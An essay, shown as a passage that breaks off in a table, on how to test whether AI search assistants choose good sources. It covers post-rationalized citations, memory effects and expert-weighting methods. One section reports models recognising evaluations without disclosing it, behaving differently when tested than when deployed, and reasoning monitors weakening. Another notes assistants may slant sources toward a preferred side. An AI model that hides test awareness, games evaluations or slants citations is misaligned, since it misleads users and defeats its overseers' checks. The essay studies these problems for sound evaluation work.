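Several experiments have found that models sometimes write an answer first and attach a source afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) named this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. For example, a model may use what it learned in training to answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then look for a passage to cite. If it finds one that states the fact, the citation looks the same as one from a model that read the passage first.

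Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model built for answering from documents. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a few words of its answer into a different passage and asked again. The model cited that passage 57% of the time when it was a relevant one the model hadn't cited before, and 12% of the time when it was a random one.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added four words of that sentence to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

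This happened to 14.0% and 14.8% of citations on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions and 9.1% on a third, but only 2.9% on questions about other web pages. Without the added words, the model didn't cite those passages for the same sentences, so the words caused the change.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None had a detectably lower rate, and one did slightly worse on the web pages (5.9%). The experiment could reliably detect an improvement of about 7 points. An assistant can evidently get better at answering questions without getting better at citing the sources of its answers.

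These two experiments show that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but not that its answer came from memory. The model may have read about Ledger in the right passage and then cited the wrong one. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possibility, that a model told to use only the passages might reasonably cite the altered one because it did contain the words.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for memory more directly. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and its passages, changed it throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that repeated the original number must have remembered it. For example, after they changed a date in passages about *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, a model still wrote 1977 and cited three passages that no longer gave that year.

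Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of citable claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation. Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory more when it knew the answer. It repeated the original value in 13.2% of cases where it could also produce that value without passages, and in 2.9% where it couldn't.

Even so, Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passages in 191 of the 220 cases where it knew the original value. The share of claims from memory rose from 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century, so some of these answers were sensible refusals to believe an absurd date. The method also can't show which source a model uses when its memory and the passages agree, as they usually would on a question about colds.

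A common safeguard is to check whether the cited passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that automated checks of this kind did no better than chance at identifying answers from memory, partly because the checkers missed contradictions the researchers had introduced. But even a perfect checker couldn't detect that an assistant had started with an answer and then chosen pages that agreed with it, because those pages would support the answer.

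*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the process inside a model that determines whether it attaches a citation. Abbas and colleagues summarize this process as a set of shallow rules of thumb that run in parallel with producing the answer.

All these studies test how assistants cite passages they are given, not how they choose pages on the open web. Khan and Bhuyan switched off their agents' own searches. But the tasks overlap at the last step, when an assistant has found many pages and must decide which to cite. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by users of four assistants. ChatGPT's searches returned an average of 43 links per request, and it cited 13% of them. Post-rationalization at this stage could help explain why the health audit by Agnoli and colleagues found so little connection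 between the accuracy of AI Overviews and the pages they cited.

### Whether the search itself starts from an answer

Studies of search queries give mixed results. *LiveBrowseComp* traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. For every model tested on BrowseComp-Plus, more than half the queries were based on information the model had produced itself rather than found in a retrieved page. That share exceeded 60% in later rounds.

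In the real conversations, by contrast, Amani and colleagues found that most query words came from the conversation or earlier results, and only a small fraction came from the model's own knowledge. The type of question probably explains much of the difference. BrowseComp questions give clues to their subject instead of naming it as ordinary questions do, so a model often has to guess a name before it can search for it. Neutral query words don't rule out answer-first selection, though, because an assistant could search for "antibiotics common cold" and still cite only the pages it agrees with.

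*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus. On the 366 questions where some agents found the key evidence and others didn't, those that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time and the others only 2.2%. This gap suggests that memory matters little, but answer-first search could also produce it. An agent that already knew the answer could search for it by name and find the page. The agents that missed the page would then mostly be ones that didn't know the answer.

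An experiment can separate these possibilities by controlling what the agent believes before it searches. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, did this with small collections of fictional documents, so that no model could already know the answers. One question was who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three documents supported the correct author and three supported someone else. In some runs, the user also said they believed the wrong person was the author but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

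The suggestion strongly affected some models. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches returned at least one page supporting the correct author in 76% of runs without the suggestion and 20.5% with it, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. The suggested name appeared in 79% of its queries, up from 14%. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect, so testers need to check the specific assistant they are evaluating.

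The keyword search in this experiment probably exaggerated the effect on retrieval, because a query with the wrong name favoured pages containing that name. The models may also have trusted the user more than they would trust their own memory. When Xiao and Yu asked the models to state their own guess before searching, accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only one model's change was statistically clear. But the models were guessing blindly about a fictional author, which is a poor test of what happens when they have learned an answer in training.

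To adapt this method to a deployed assistant, testers could ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong answer suggested, and give each set of sources to the reader. If the reader does much worse with the second set, an expected answer influences the assistant's choice of pages.

### Splitting the gain by what the assistant knew

A simpler check is to ask the assistant every question with search switched off and divide the results according to whether it knew the answer. Suppose it could answer 250 of the 400 questions without sources:

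| Assistant's answer without sources | Questions | Reader right only with assistant's sources | Reader right only with baseline's sources | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 250 | 44 | 14 | +12 points |
| Not correct | 150 | 8 | 14 | −4 points |
| All questions | 400 | 52 | 28 | +6 points |

The overall gain is the average of the two groups, weighted by the number of questions:

(250 × 12 + 150 × (−4)) / 400 = 6 points

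The whole gain comes from questions the assistant could already answer. On the other 150, there is no sign that its sources were better than an ordinary search engine's. They may not have been worse either, since the 95% interval for the change of −4 points runs from about −10 to 2. But the gap between the two groups of questions is 16 points, with an interval of about 8 to 24, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

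If the assistant were simply a good judge of evidence, its sources should have helped in both groups. But the difference between the groups doesn't prove that it chose sources to match answers it already knew. Questions that a model can answer from memory tend to be about well-documented subjects, where a careful searcher may have more good pages to choose from. One way to check is to run a second search method that has no answers in memory, such as keyword search. If it also beats the baseline by much more on the 250 questions than on the 150, the difference may come from the questions rather than the assistant's memory.

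The reader's mistakes provide another clue. If the assistant wrongly believes that an event happened in 1987, and the reader also answers 1987 after reading the assistant's pages, the belief may well have influenced the choice of pages. This is less likely if the reader gives a different wrong year. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so testers would instead compare the reader's accuracy on questions the assistant got wrong with the reader's accuracy on questions where the assistant said it didn't know. Choosing pages to fit an answer should do more harm when the assistant has a wrong answer than when it has none.

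The split depends on classifying the questions correctly. Testers must first make sure that the assistant didn't search. Amani and colleagues found that, given the same 1,000 requests, GPT-5.3 chose to search on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The assistant should also answer each question several times, because one correct "no" may be a lucky guess. Repetition doesn't solve this completely, since a model may make the same guess every time.

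A model may also hold knowledge that its answers don't show. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared the knowledge three models expressed in their answers with the knowledge detectable in their internal calculations. The models held more knowledge internally than they expressed, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases, a model could recognize the right answer perfectly but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An assistant might therefore fail a question without sources but still recognize the answer on a page. Some of the 150 "unknown" questions may be partly known, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

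Splitting the questions also makes each group smaller. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a 6-point gain among the unknown questions would take about 320 of them, so the full test would need about 850 questions at the proportions in this example. It usually takes less work to run the closed-book check before collecting any sources and then add more questions that the assistant fails.

### Finding questions that memory can't answer

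Testers can also choose questions whose answers the assistant is unlikely to know, such as questions about facts from after its training. *LiveBrowseComp* uses facts that are both recent and obscure, because developers may update a model with major news within days. Its results suggest that memory had been inflating scores on the older BrowseComp questions. People found the two sets about equally hard, but GLM 5.1 scored 68.0% on BrowseComp and 33.9% on *LiveBrowseComp*. DeepSeek v3.2 dropped less, from 51.4% to 37.6%, and so ranked above GLM 5.1 on the newer set.

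In *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025) compared 22 methods of ranking search results by relevance, a task closer to source selection. They used established question sets and queries about events that happened after the models were trained. Methods based on large language models did best on familiar queries, but their performance on new ones varied.

Testing with recent facts has drawbacks. Many such facts are names, dates or scores, with little conflicting evidence to weigh. A new medical finding may take years of further research to settle. The assistant may also predict the outcomes of events that its training data doesn't cover. If a new trial tested antibiotics for colds, the assistant would presumably predict no benefit, and could choose pages that agree.

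The most revealing recent questions are those whose accepted answer changed after the assistant was trained. The answer it remembers is now wrong, so choosing sources that support that answer should lower the reader's score, while judging the new evidence well should raise it. Few questions qualify, because the new answer must also be well established. Results on even 20 or 30 would be worth reporting separately, although that is too few for a precise estimate.

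Obscure facts can be old, which gives their answers more time to settle. A question about a rare disease or a minor historical dispute may be unfamiliar to the model even if the evidence is decades old. But there may be only a few relevant pages, in which case the assistant and the search engine will probably find the same ones. People also rarely ask such questions.

The most controlled option is to alter the facts in a frozen collection. *SynthWorlds* (2025) builds two matching collections, one with real names and one with invented names that keep the same relationships. If Vancouver gets a new name, for instance, it is still a city named after a person. The difference in a model's performance between the two collections measures how much its knowledge of the real world helps:

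knowledge advantage = performance with real names − performance with invented names

A source test could apply the same formula to the accuracy gain. If the assistant beat the baseline by 6 points in the real collection and by 1 point in the renamed one, about 5 points of its gain would depend on prior knowledge. This works only if the two collections are equally difficult. *MemoReason* (2026) notes that some earlier tests compared invented documents with an unrelated set of real ones, or rewrote the passages in ways that could move the evidence. To address this, it produces the real and invented versions from the same templates.

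An altered collection can still contain the original answers. Abbas and colleagues at first changed dates in the text of their passages but not in the titles, so a model could read the original year in a title and the test would count its answer as memory. After they corrected the titles and excluded questions that contained the original value, the share of answers counted as memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

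Larger models may also detect the changes. Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered date but also flagged it as doubtful in 25.7% of cases, while models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did so in less than 1%. When asked about the last season of *Jersey Shore*, for example, it gave the false year 2029 and added that the dates looked too high. It still flagged the date in 7.9% of cases when the researchers moved dates by only two to five years. Qwen2.5-14B is small by current standards, so today's leading assistants may detect many more of the changes. An assistant that treats the documents as a possible test or a faulty collection may not choose sources as it normally would. Invented names should reduce this problem, since the model has no remembered facts about them.

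Outside testers can't restrict consumer assistants to a frozen collection, so their practical options are the closed-book split and questions about recent or obscure facts.

### When prior knowledge is part of the skill

A reasonable objection to subtracting the effect of memory is that knowing things is part of choosing sources well. A medical librarian who knows that antibiotics don't cure colds will be suspicious of a clinic's page that says they do. Having to forget this before every search would not make the librarian better at the job. On this view, the subtraction removes part of the skill that the test should measure.

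The experiments give this view some support. When Xiao and Yu suggested the correct answer before the search, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points, depending on the model. Starting with the right idea can therefore help an agent find good evidence, even if a wrong idea would mislead it.

Prior knowledge also includes knowing where and how to look. A librarian knows that Cochrane publishes systematic reviews and which terms researchers use for a disease. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial research, found similar knowledge in Claude Fable 5. Of the pages it tried to open, 26.7% were on sites that hadn't appeared in its earlier searches, such as the US financial regulator's sec.gov. Knowing where company filings are kept is different from knowing what a particular filing contains, and it can help with questions whose answers the model has never seen. However, addresses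 that models recalled failed to open more often than those they found by searching.

Testers can separate knowledge of sources from remembered answers by changing the findings in a frozen collection while keeping the publishers' real names. An assistant that still does well is probably using what it knows about sources. If its gain disappears, it was probably relying on remembered answers. The closed-book split is less precise, but a gain on the questions the assistant couldn't answer from memory suggests that it knows something useful about searching or judging sources.

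How much the distinction matters depends on what someone wants from the assistant. A person with an everyday question about colds mainly needs pages that lead to the right answer, and it matters little to them whether the assistant chose those pages through memory or judgement. The overall gain of 6 points is the relevant figure for them if the test questions resemble the ones people ask and the assistant already knows the answers to a similar share of both.

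The result for the 150 unknown questions matters more to a researcher looking into a new drug or a journalist following a story that broke last week. The assistant can't rely on remembered answers to those questions, and in this example it showed no advantage over an ordinary search.

The objection fails altogether for someone who opens the links to check whether the assistant is right. Suppose the assistant cites five pages that all say antibiotics don't help with colds. If it looked for pages that agreed with its answer, they are much weaker evidence than five pages chosen independently. It could have found five such pages even if it were wrong, as long as five pages on the web made the same mistake. A separate search that doesn't mention the answer would be a better way to check it.

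## Why a gain on settled questions may not hold on contested ones

Suppose an assistant's sources raise a reader's accuracy by 6 points on 400 settled questions. The reader then asks whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs, a question on which economists disagree, and trusts the assistant's choice of sources because of that result. The reasoning has three steps:

1. On settled questions, readers answer more accurately from the assistant's sources than from the baseline's.
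2. The assistant chooses sources in the same way on contested questions, and this has the same effect on readers.
3. Therefore, the assistant's sources are also better than the baseline's on contested questions.

The test supports only the claim that an assistant's way of choosing sources improves its answers to settled questions. People rarely state the second step, that the gain will hold on contested questions, and it can fail in two ways. The assistant may choose sources differently when a subject is political or commercially sensitive. Or it may choose them the same way with a different effect, because a habit that helps readers when one side is plainly wrong can mislead them when either side might be right. A gain's carry-over is the extent to which it holds on contested questions.

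It's also unclear what "better" means in the third step, because nobody can mark an answer about the minimum wage right or wrong. A reasonable standard is that good sources leave the reader about as confident as the evidence as a whole warrants.

### How risk analysts make the same inference

Risk analysts have relied on a similar inference for decades. They often need a number that nobody can measure, so they ask experts to estimate it and then decide whose estimates to trust. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes one method, the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988.

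Each expert answers two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones the analysts care about but can't answer from existing data. Calibration questions come from the same field, and the analysts know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The analysts score each expert on the calibration questions and give the better scorers more weight on the target questions.

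The score is the product of two parts, statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy measures how well the expert's ranges fit the facts. On ten questions, an accurate expert should expect one true value to fall outside the ranges. Three or more would fall outside about 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time. Information rewards narrow ranges, because a very wide range usually contains the true value but is seldom useful. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

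In one application, nine experts estimated how much damage invasive species from ocean-going ships had done to the US Great Lakes. The 13 calibration questions covered figures such as the weight of fish landed commercially in 2006, which government agencies had not yet published. The target questions included some whose answers nobody will ever observe, such as what the same figures would have been if the St Lawrence Seaway, which lets ocean-going ships into the lakes, had never opened. All nine experts had strong credentials, but seven scored below 0.001 for statistical accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and received no weight.

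A test of an assistant's sources works the same way, with settled questions as the calibration questions and contested ones as the targets. Relying on reputation would be easier in both cases, but it seems to work poorly. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels in which the experts' rankings of one another matched their years of experience and publication records, but not their performance. Agnoli and colleagues found that the accuracy of AI Overviews' answers had little to do with the credibility ratings of the pages they cited.

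### The dispute over whether the weights work

The usual alternative to weighting experts by performance is to weight them equally. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in all but one. However, the comparison used the same calibration questions that set the weights, which gives performance weights an advantage.

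Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, had already asked whether the weights would do as well on other questions. He took 14 earlier studies, removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and checked the result on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least this well about 21% of the time.

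Cooke (2008) replied in *Response to discussants* that this procedure may be unfair to performance weights. Removing a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly and lowers the weight of those who answered it well, so the new weights lean towards a bad answer on the question that Clemen then used as the test.

Colson and Cooke illustrate the problem with a coin toss. One forecaster says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so their combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail from the record, the first forecaster appears four times as good as the second. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, and the analyst tests it on the removed tail. The bias is real, but two forecasters with such opposite views are an extreme case, and the example doesn't show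 how much the bias affected Clemen's 14 studies.

Cooke's own check used 13 studies with at least 16 calibration questions each. He split the questions in half, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

Colson and Cooke later used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to test them, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of their 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the analysis to 49 studies in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), and performance weights did better in 42.

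The advantage was much smaller on held-out questions, which had played no part in setting the weights. In the 33 studies, the combined score with performance weights was typically 3.4 times the score with equal weights on the original questions, but only 1.4 times on the held-out ones. This advantage also came entirely from narrower ranges. Average statistical accuracy on held-out questions in the larger collection was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). Performance weights also failed in some individual studies. In one, they did better than equal weights on the original questions but worse on held-out questions for every size of split.

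Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just noise, perhaps because some had been tired or distracted. They shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did in 20. Some experts therefore seem to be consistently better than others, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that noise could fully explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

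Cooke helped invent the method and co-wrote both later analyses, so independent work is particularly useful here. In *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022) found much the same pattern, with performance weights ahead on the combined score but not on statistical accuracy. Overall, the evidence suggests that doing well on some questions predicts doing somewhat better on similar ones.

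### Held-out questions still have known answers

All of these checks used calibration questions. Holding some of them back tests whether a result extends to new questions, but only ones with known answers. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later observed the answers to target questions in only two of 45 older studies and in none of the 33 newer ones. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to the target questions if the differences between experts come from something specific to the calibration questions.

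The same limit applies to an assistant. Testers could set aside 80 of their 400 settled questions and find a 6-point gain on those too. This would be good evidence that the gain holds on other settled questions, but it wouldn't show whether it holds on contested ones, such as questions about the minimum wage.

Users of the classical model try to narrow the gap by taking calibration questions from the experts' own field, because general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, don't predict how well experts will do on their own subject. By the same reasoning, a gain on health questions is weak evidence that an assistant chooses better sources on economics.

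Hemming and colleagues studied expert weighting when many of the calibration questions come from outside the field. Weights based on these irrelevant questions performed about as well as weights based on relevant ones. Relevance may matter less than analysts had assumed, or neither set of weights may have been very good at identifying the best experts. Results on the original questions also did not accurately predict how the weights would perform on irrelevant held-out questions. Hemming and colleagues recommend weighting experts equally when no relevant calibration questions are available. By the same reasoning, someone choosing between an assistant and a search engine would treat the two as equally good on subjects the test didn't cover.

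The classical model also suits only questions whose answers could be measured, at least in theory. Colson and Cooke give the example of a new substance's toxicity to humans, which researchers could measure in theory but not in practice. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is arguably a question of this kind, although Colson and Cooke warn that nobody may have any expertise in predicting outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. Nobody could measure whether the minimum wage is fair, even in theory. Many public disputes involve both kinds of question, and the classical model offers no precedent for a gain on settled questions carrying over to questions like fairness.

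Experts in the classical model don't know the answers to the calibration questions, so they have to use the same kind of judgement on them as on the target questions. But an assistant often already knows the answers to settled questions, so only the ones it can't answer without searching closely match calibration questions.

### Goldman's case for checkable claims

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered the problem from the reader's side. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, when the novice doesn't know enough to judge the dispute directly. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

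- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what third parties think of the two experts, including their formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases on the question
- their past track records.

Track records are useful because novices can check some of an expert's claims. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if only someone with the relevant expertise can tell whether it is true, and "exoteric" if a novice can find out, immediately or later. A patient can't judge a doctor's account of how a drug acts on the immune system, but can see whether a rash clears up within the week, as the doctor predicted. If the doctor's predictions keep coming true, the patient has a reason to believe the account without understanding it.

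Goldman says that expertise includes both a store of true beliefs and the skill to use them to answer new questions. A good record on claims that can be checked supports trust in claims that can't be, to the extent that the record reflects this skill.

Human experts who know many settled answers are usually also good at solving problems in their field, because they acquire much of their knowledge by working on such problems. A language model can learn a huge number of settled answers by reading them, so its record on settled questions is weaker evidence of skill than the same record would be for a doctor.

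### When leaving out one side misleads

Some of an assistant's gain may come from leaving out misleading pages. In a test on settled questions, any page that disagrees with the answer key counts as wrong. An assistant that always dropped the minority view would therefore tend to raise the reader's score, even if it never examined the evidence for that view.

The same habit can do harm when the question is open. Suppose the whole body of evidence makes it 60% likely that a small rise in the minimum wage costs few jobs. (The figures here are illustrative.) A reader who sees only the pages that support this claim ends up 90% confident in it, when a fair selection would have left them 60% confident.

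One way to measure the damage is the squared error. If a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, this is the square of the gap between that number and the reader's confidence. For a claim with probability p of being true and a reader with confidence q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right reflects how uncertain the evidence is, and the choice of sources can't change it. The second term is the penalty for being more or less confident than the evidence warrants. For the minimum-wage claim, the first term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The second term is zero for the reader with the fair selection and (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 for the other reader, whose total is 0.33.

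The table compares this with a settled claim that is 98% likely to be true:

| Claim | Pages the reader sees | Reader's confidence | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled (98% likely) | Some on each side | 80% | 0.05 |
| Settled (98% likely) | One side only | 97% | 0.02 |
| Contested (60% likely) | Fair selection | 60% | 0.24 |
| Contested (60% likely) | One side only | 90% | 0.33 |

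Leaving out the dissent cuts the error on the settled claim by more than half but raises it by more than a third on the contested one. Someone who read nothing about the minimum wage and stayed at 50% would have an expected error of 0.25, which is lower than the expected error after reading the one-sided pages.

Counting correct answers would not reveal this harm. If the evidence makes "yes" 60% likely to be correct on each of a set of questions, a reader who is 60% confident and a reader who is 90% confident will both answer "yes" and both be right about 60% of the time. But the extra confidence can lead to a worse decision. A patient who would have back surgery only if it were at least 75% likely to help should decline at 60%, but would accept if one-sided sources had raised their confidence to 90%.

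Always citing both sides equally doesn't solve the problem. If this left the reader only 50% confident in the settled claim, the expected error would be 0.25 instead of 0.02. A good assistant has to leave out dissent when the evidence against it is overwhelming and include it when the question is open. A test of only settled questions can't show whether an assistant does this, because it rewards leaving out dissent every time.

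One-sided sources also deprive readers of a way to judge the dispute. Goldman points out that a novice can learn something from how two experts respond to each other, even without understanding all their evidence. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. A reader whose five pages all come from one side never sees the other side's replies.

### How much a gain should change one's mind

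Even if readers accept that a careful selector would also do well on contested questions, they still have to decide how likely it is that the assistant is one, and not an answer-first selector. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, gives the effect of a positive result:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (probability of a gain from a careful selector / probability of a gain from an answer-first selector)

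Suppose someone starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely. A careful selector would show a clear gain with probability 0.9. An answer-first selector would do so with probability 0.8, because it already knows most of the answers and finds pages that state them. These probabilities are again illustrative. The ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so even odds become 1.125 to 1:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

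The person has moved only from 50% to 53%, because both explanations predicted a gain.

The result is much more informative if the gain is on questions that the assistant couldn't answer without searching. An answer-first selector has no correct answer to start from there, so suppose it would show a clear gain with probability only 0.2:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

The starting point matters too. A sceptic who began by giving careful selection a 20% chance would reach only 53% after the same result.

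Adding more questions doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of selector if the assistant already knows the answers. Both kinds have a real advantage on such questions, so a large enough test would detect it almost every time for either one, and the ratio of their detection rates would approach 1. On unfamiliar questions, a larger test does help. If an answer-first selector has no real advantage there, it will show a significant gain by chance only about 2.5% of the time, however large the test. A careful selector will show one more often as the test grows. The ratio could approach 40, which would raise a 50% probability that the assistant is a careful selector to about 98%.

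The absence of a gain needs the same treatment. In the earlier example, the assistant's sources did slightly worse than the baseline's on the 150 questions it couldn't answer from memory. That sounds damning, but the group is small. By the earlier calculations, a careful selector with a true gain of 6 points would show a significant gain on 150 questions only about 40% of the time. It would therefore fail to show one 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the answer-first selector:

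0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 43%

So the missing gain should only move someone from 50% to 43%.

### Preferences that appear only when something is at stake

An assistant could weigh evidence carefully on medical questions and still favour one side on the minimum wage. Goldman lists an expert's interests and biases separately from their track record, and describes those interests as relating to the question at issue. An economist with an excellent forecasting record might still be a poor guide to a merger if one of the companies is paying for the advice.

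An assistant might acquire a political leaning from its training text or from the people who rated its answers. It might favour particular publishers or shops because its developer has a commercial agreement with them. Few people have much to gain from a wrong answer about putting ice on a burn, so these preferences would be unlikely to show up in answers to questions like that.

Even a settled question with high stakes may not expose an assistant's preference for one side, because few respectable pages may support the wrong answer. Suppose an assistant cites five pages, all respectable, and favors the side it prefers whenever it can. If 19 of the 20 respectable pages on a settled question give the correct answer, an assistant that prefers the wrong answer can cite at most one page supporting it, and the reader will probably still answer correctly. If the 20 respectable pages on a contested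 question divide evenly, the assistant can take all five citations from the side it prefers, and each page would look reasonable on its own.

A gain on settled questions is weak evidence about how common such preferences are, because an assistant with a strong preference could score as well as one with none.

### When an assistant recognises a test

Settled questions may also make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

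Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, warns that a model capable of both deception and recognising tests may try to appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently once deployed. A model could also choose sources differently during tests without any deception. Developers often train models on questions with known answers and reward correct answers. This could teach a model to search more thoroughly when a question looks like an exam, but not when an ordinary user asks about the minimum wage. Alternatively, the model could treat exam questions as a test of memory and search less. There is no direct evidence that either happens with source selection.

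Some test questions, such as BrowseComp's, are much easier to recognise as test questions than others. Anyone could ask "Do antibiotics shorten a common cold?", although 50 health questions in a row with the same wording might still look like a test.

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that it recognized a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how developers have one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. The institute's tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that a model treated a question as genuine because its reasoning never mentioned a test. They can make recognition less likely by wording questions as users would and asking each one in a separate conversation,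 mixed in with ordinary requests.

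## Tests that come closer to contested questions

Testers can't measure carry-over directly, because contested questions have no answer key. They can instead use questions that were contested until recently, or facts that people still argue about although the evidence is clear. They can also look for bias in ways that need no answer key.

### Disputes that evidence later settled

In spring 2020, doctors disagreed about whether hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, helped people in hospital with COVID-19. Large trials later found that it didn't. Testers can ask an assistant this question but restrict its search, and the baseline's, to pages from before those trials. Both systems then have to choose among the conflicting reports available at the time, and the trials provide the correct answer. The reader should give a probability, scored by squared error as in the previous section, because the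 early reports may have justified only moderate confidence either way.

A date limit on a live search engine isn't enough, because later information often gets through. When El Lahib and colleagues had a model make forecasts from date-limited Google results, its average squared error was 0.24 with leak-free pages and 0.10 with pages that strongly hinted at the outcome or stated it.

Ranking causes a subtler problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that Google doesn't use its 2022 ranking methods when a user asks for results from 2022. An early article that doubted hydroxychloroquine may rank higher now than it did then because it turned out to be right. Both source sets could then benefit from hindsight, and the accuracy gain might only show which system benefited more. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*,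 avoided this by using an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before their cut-off date, which they searched using only statistics from the archive.

Even with a frozen archive, the models can use what they learned in training. The training data of any assistant trained since 2020 probably included reports of the hydroxychloroquine trials, so the assistant can look for early articles that doubted the drug, and a reader model can answer without using the articles at all. The test therefore needs disputes that ended after both models were trained. Few disputes qualify, and the list gets shorter with each new model.

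Asking a model the questions without sources shows whether it can answer them from memory. Wang and colleagues did this with eight models and 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026. The best model did only slightly better than answering 50% every time, so none seems to have known the outcomes.

Even without leakage, settled disputes overrepresent questions that better data can answer. Researchers could give hydroxychloroquine to some patients and not others, and count deaths within weeks. Nobody can run an equivalent trial of a national minimum wage, and people also disagree about how to weigh higher pay against lost jobs. An assistant that is good at finding data would therefore look better on settled disputes than on those that remain open.

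Testers can skew the sample further by choosing cases they remember. Famous reversals, such as the discovery that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, would favour an assistant that tends to cite dissenters. Other samples can favour an assistant that follows the majority. Wang and colleagues note that Hindcast, another forecasting test, kept only Polymarket questions on which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won.

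A fairer sample starts from a list made before anyone knew the answers. Testers could take every treatment question for which Cochrane reviews found the evidence inconclusive in 2015 and check which ones later trials settled. If trials settled 30 of 200, the test result applies to questions like those 30, and readers can see that it leaves out the other 170.

### Forecasts whose outcomes are now known

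Forecasting questions avoid the memory problem if testers save the sources before the event happens. They also resemble contested questions because informed people disagree about them and nobody can look up the answer. Many forecasting questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet on events and the market price serves as the bettors' combined probability.

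The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared error averaged over the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the reader gives an event a 70% chance using the assistant's pages and a 55% chance using the baseline's, and the event happens, the squared errors are 0.09 and about 0.20. The baseline's Brier score minus the assistant's is the counterpart of the accuracy gain.

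Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, made almost exactly this comparison between four commercial search services. They took 150 market questions that were due to close within two weeks, and every two days they saved what each service returned. All four services received the same initial queries. Once the outcomes were known, Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast each question from each service's saved results. These are the scores for its last forecast before the event, on the 144 questions that had settled:

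| Sources | Brier score (lower is better) | Forecasts on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | – |
| Serper | 0.255 | 59.4% |
| Tavily | 0.218 | 62.8% |
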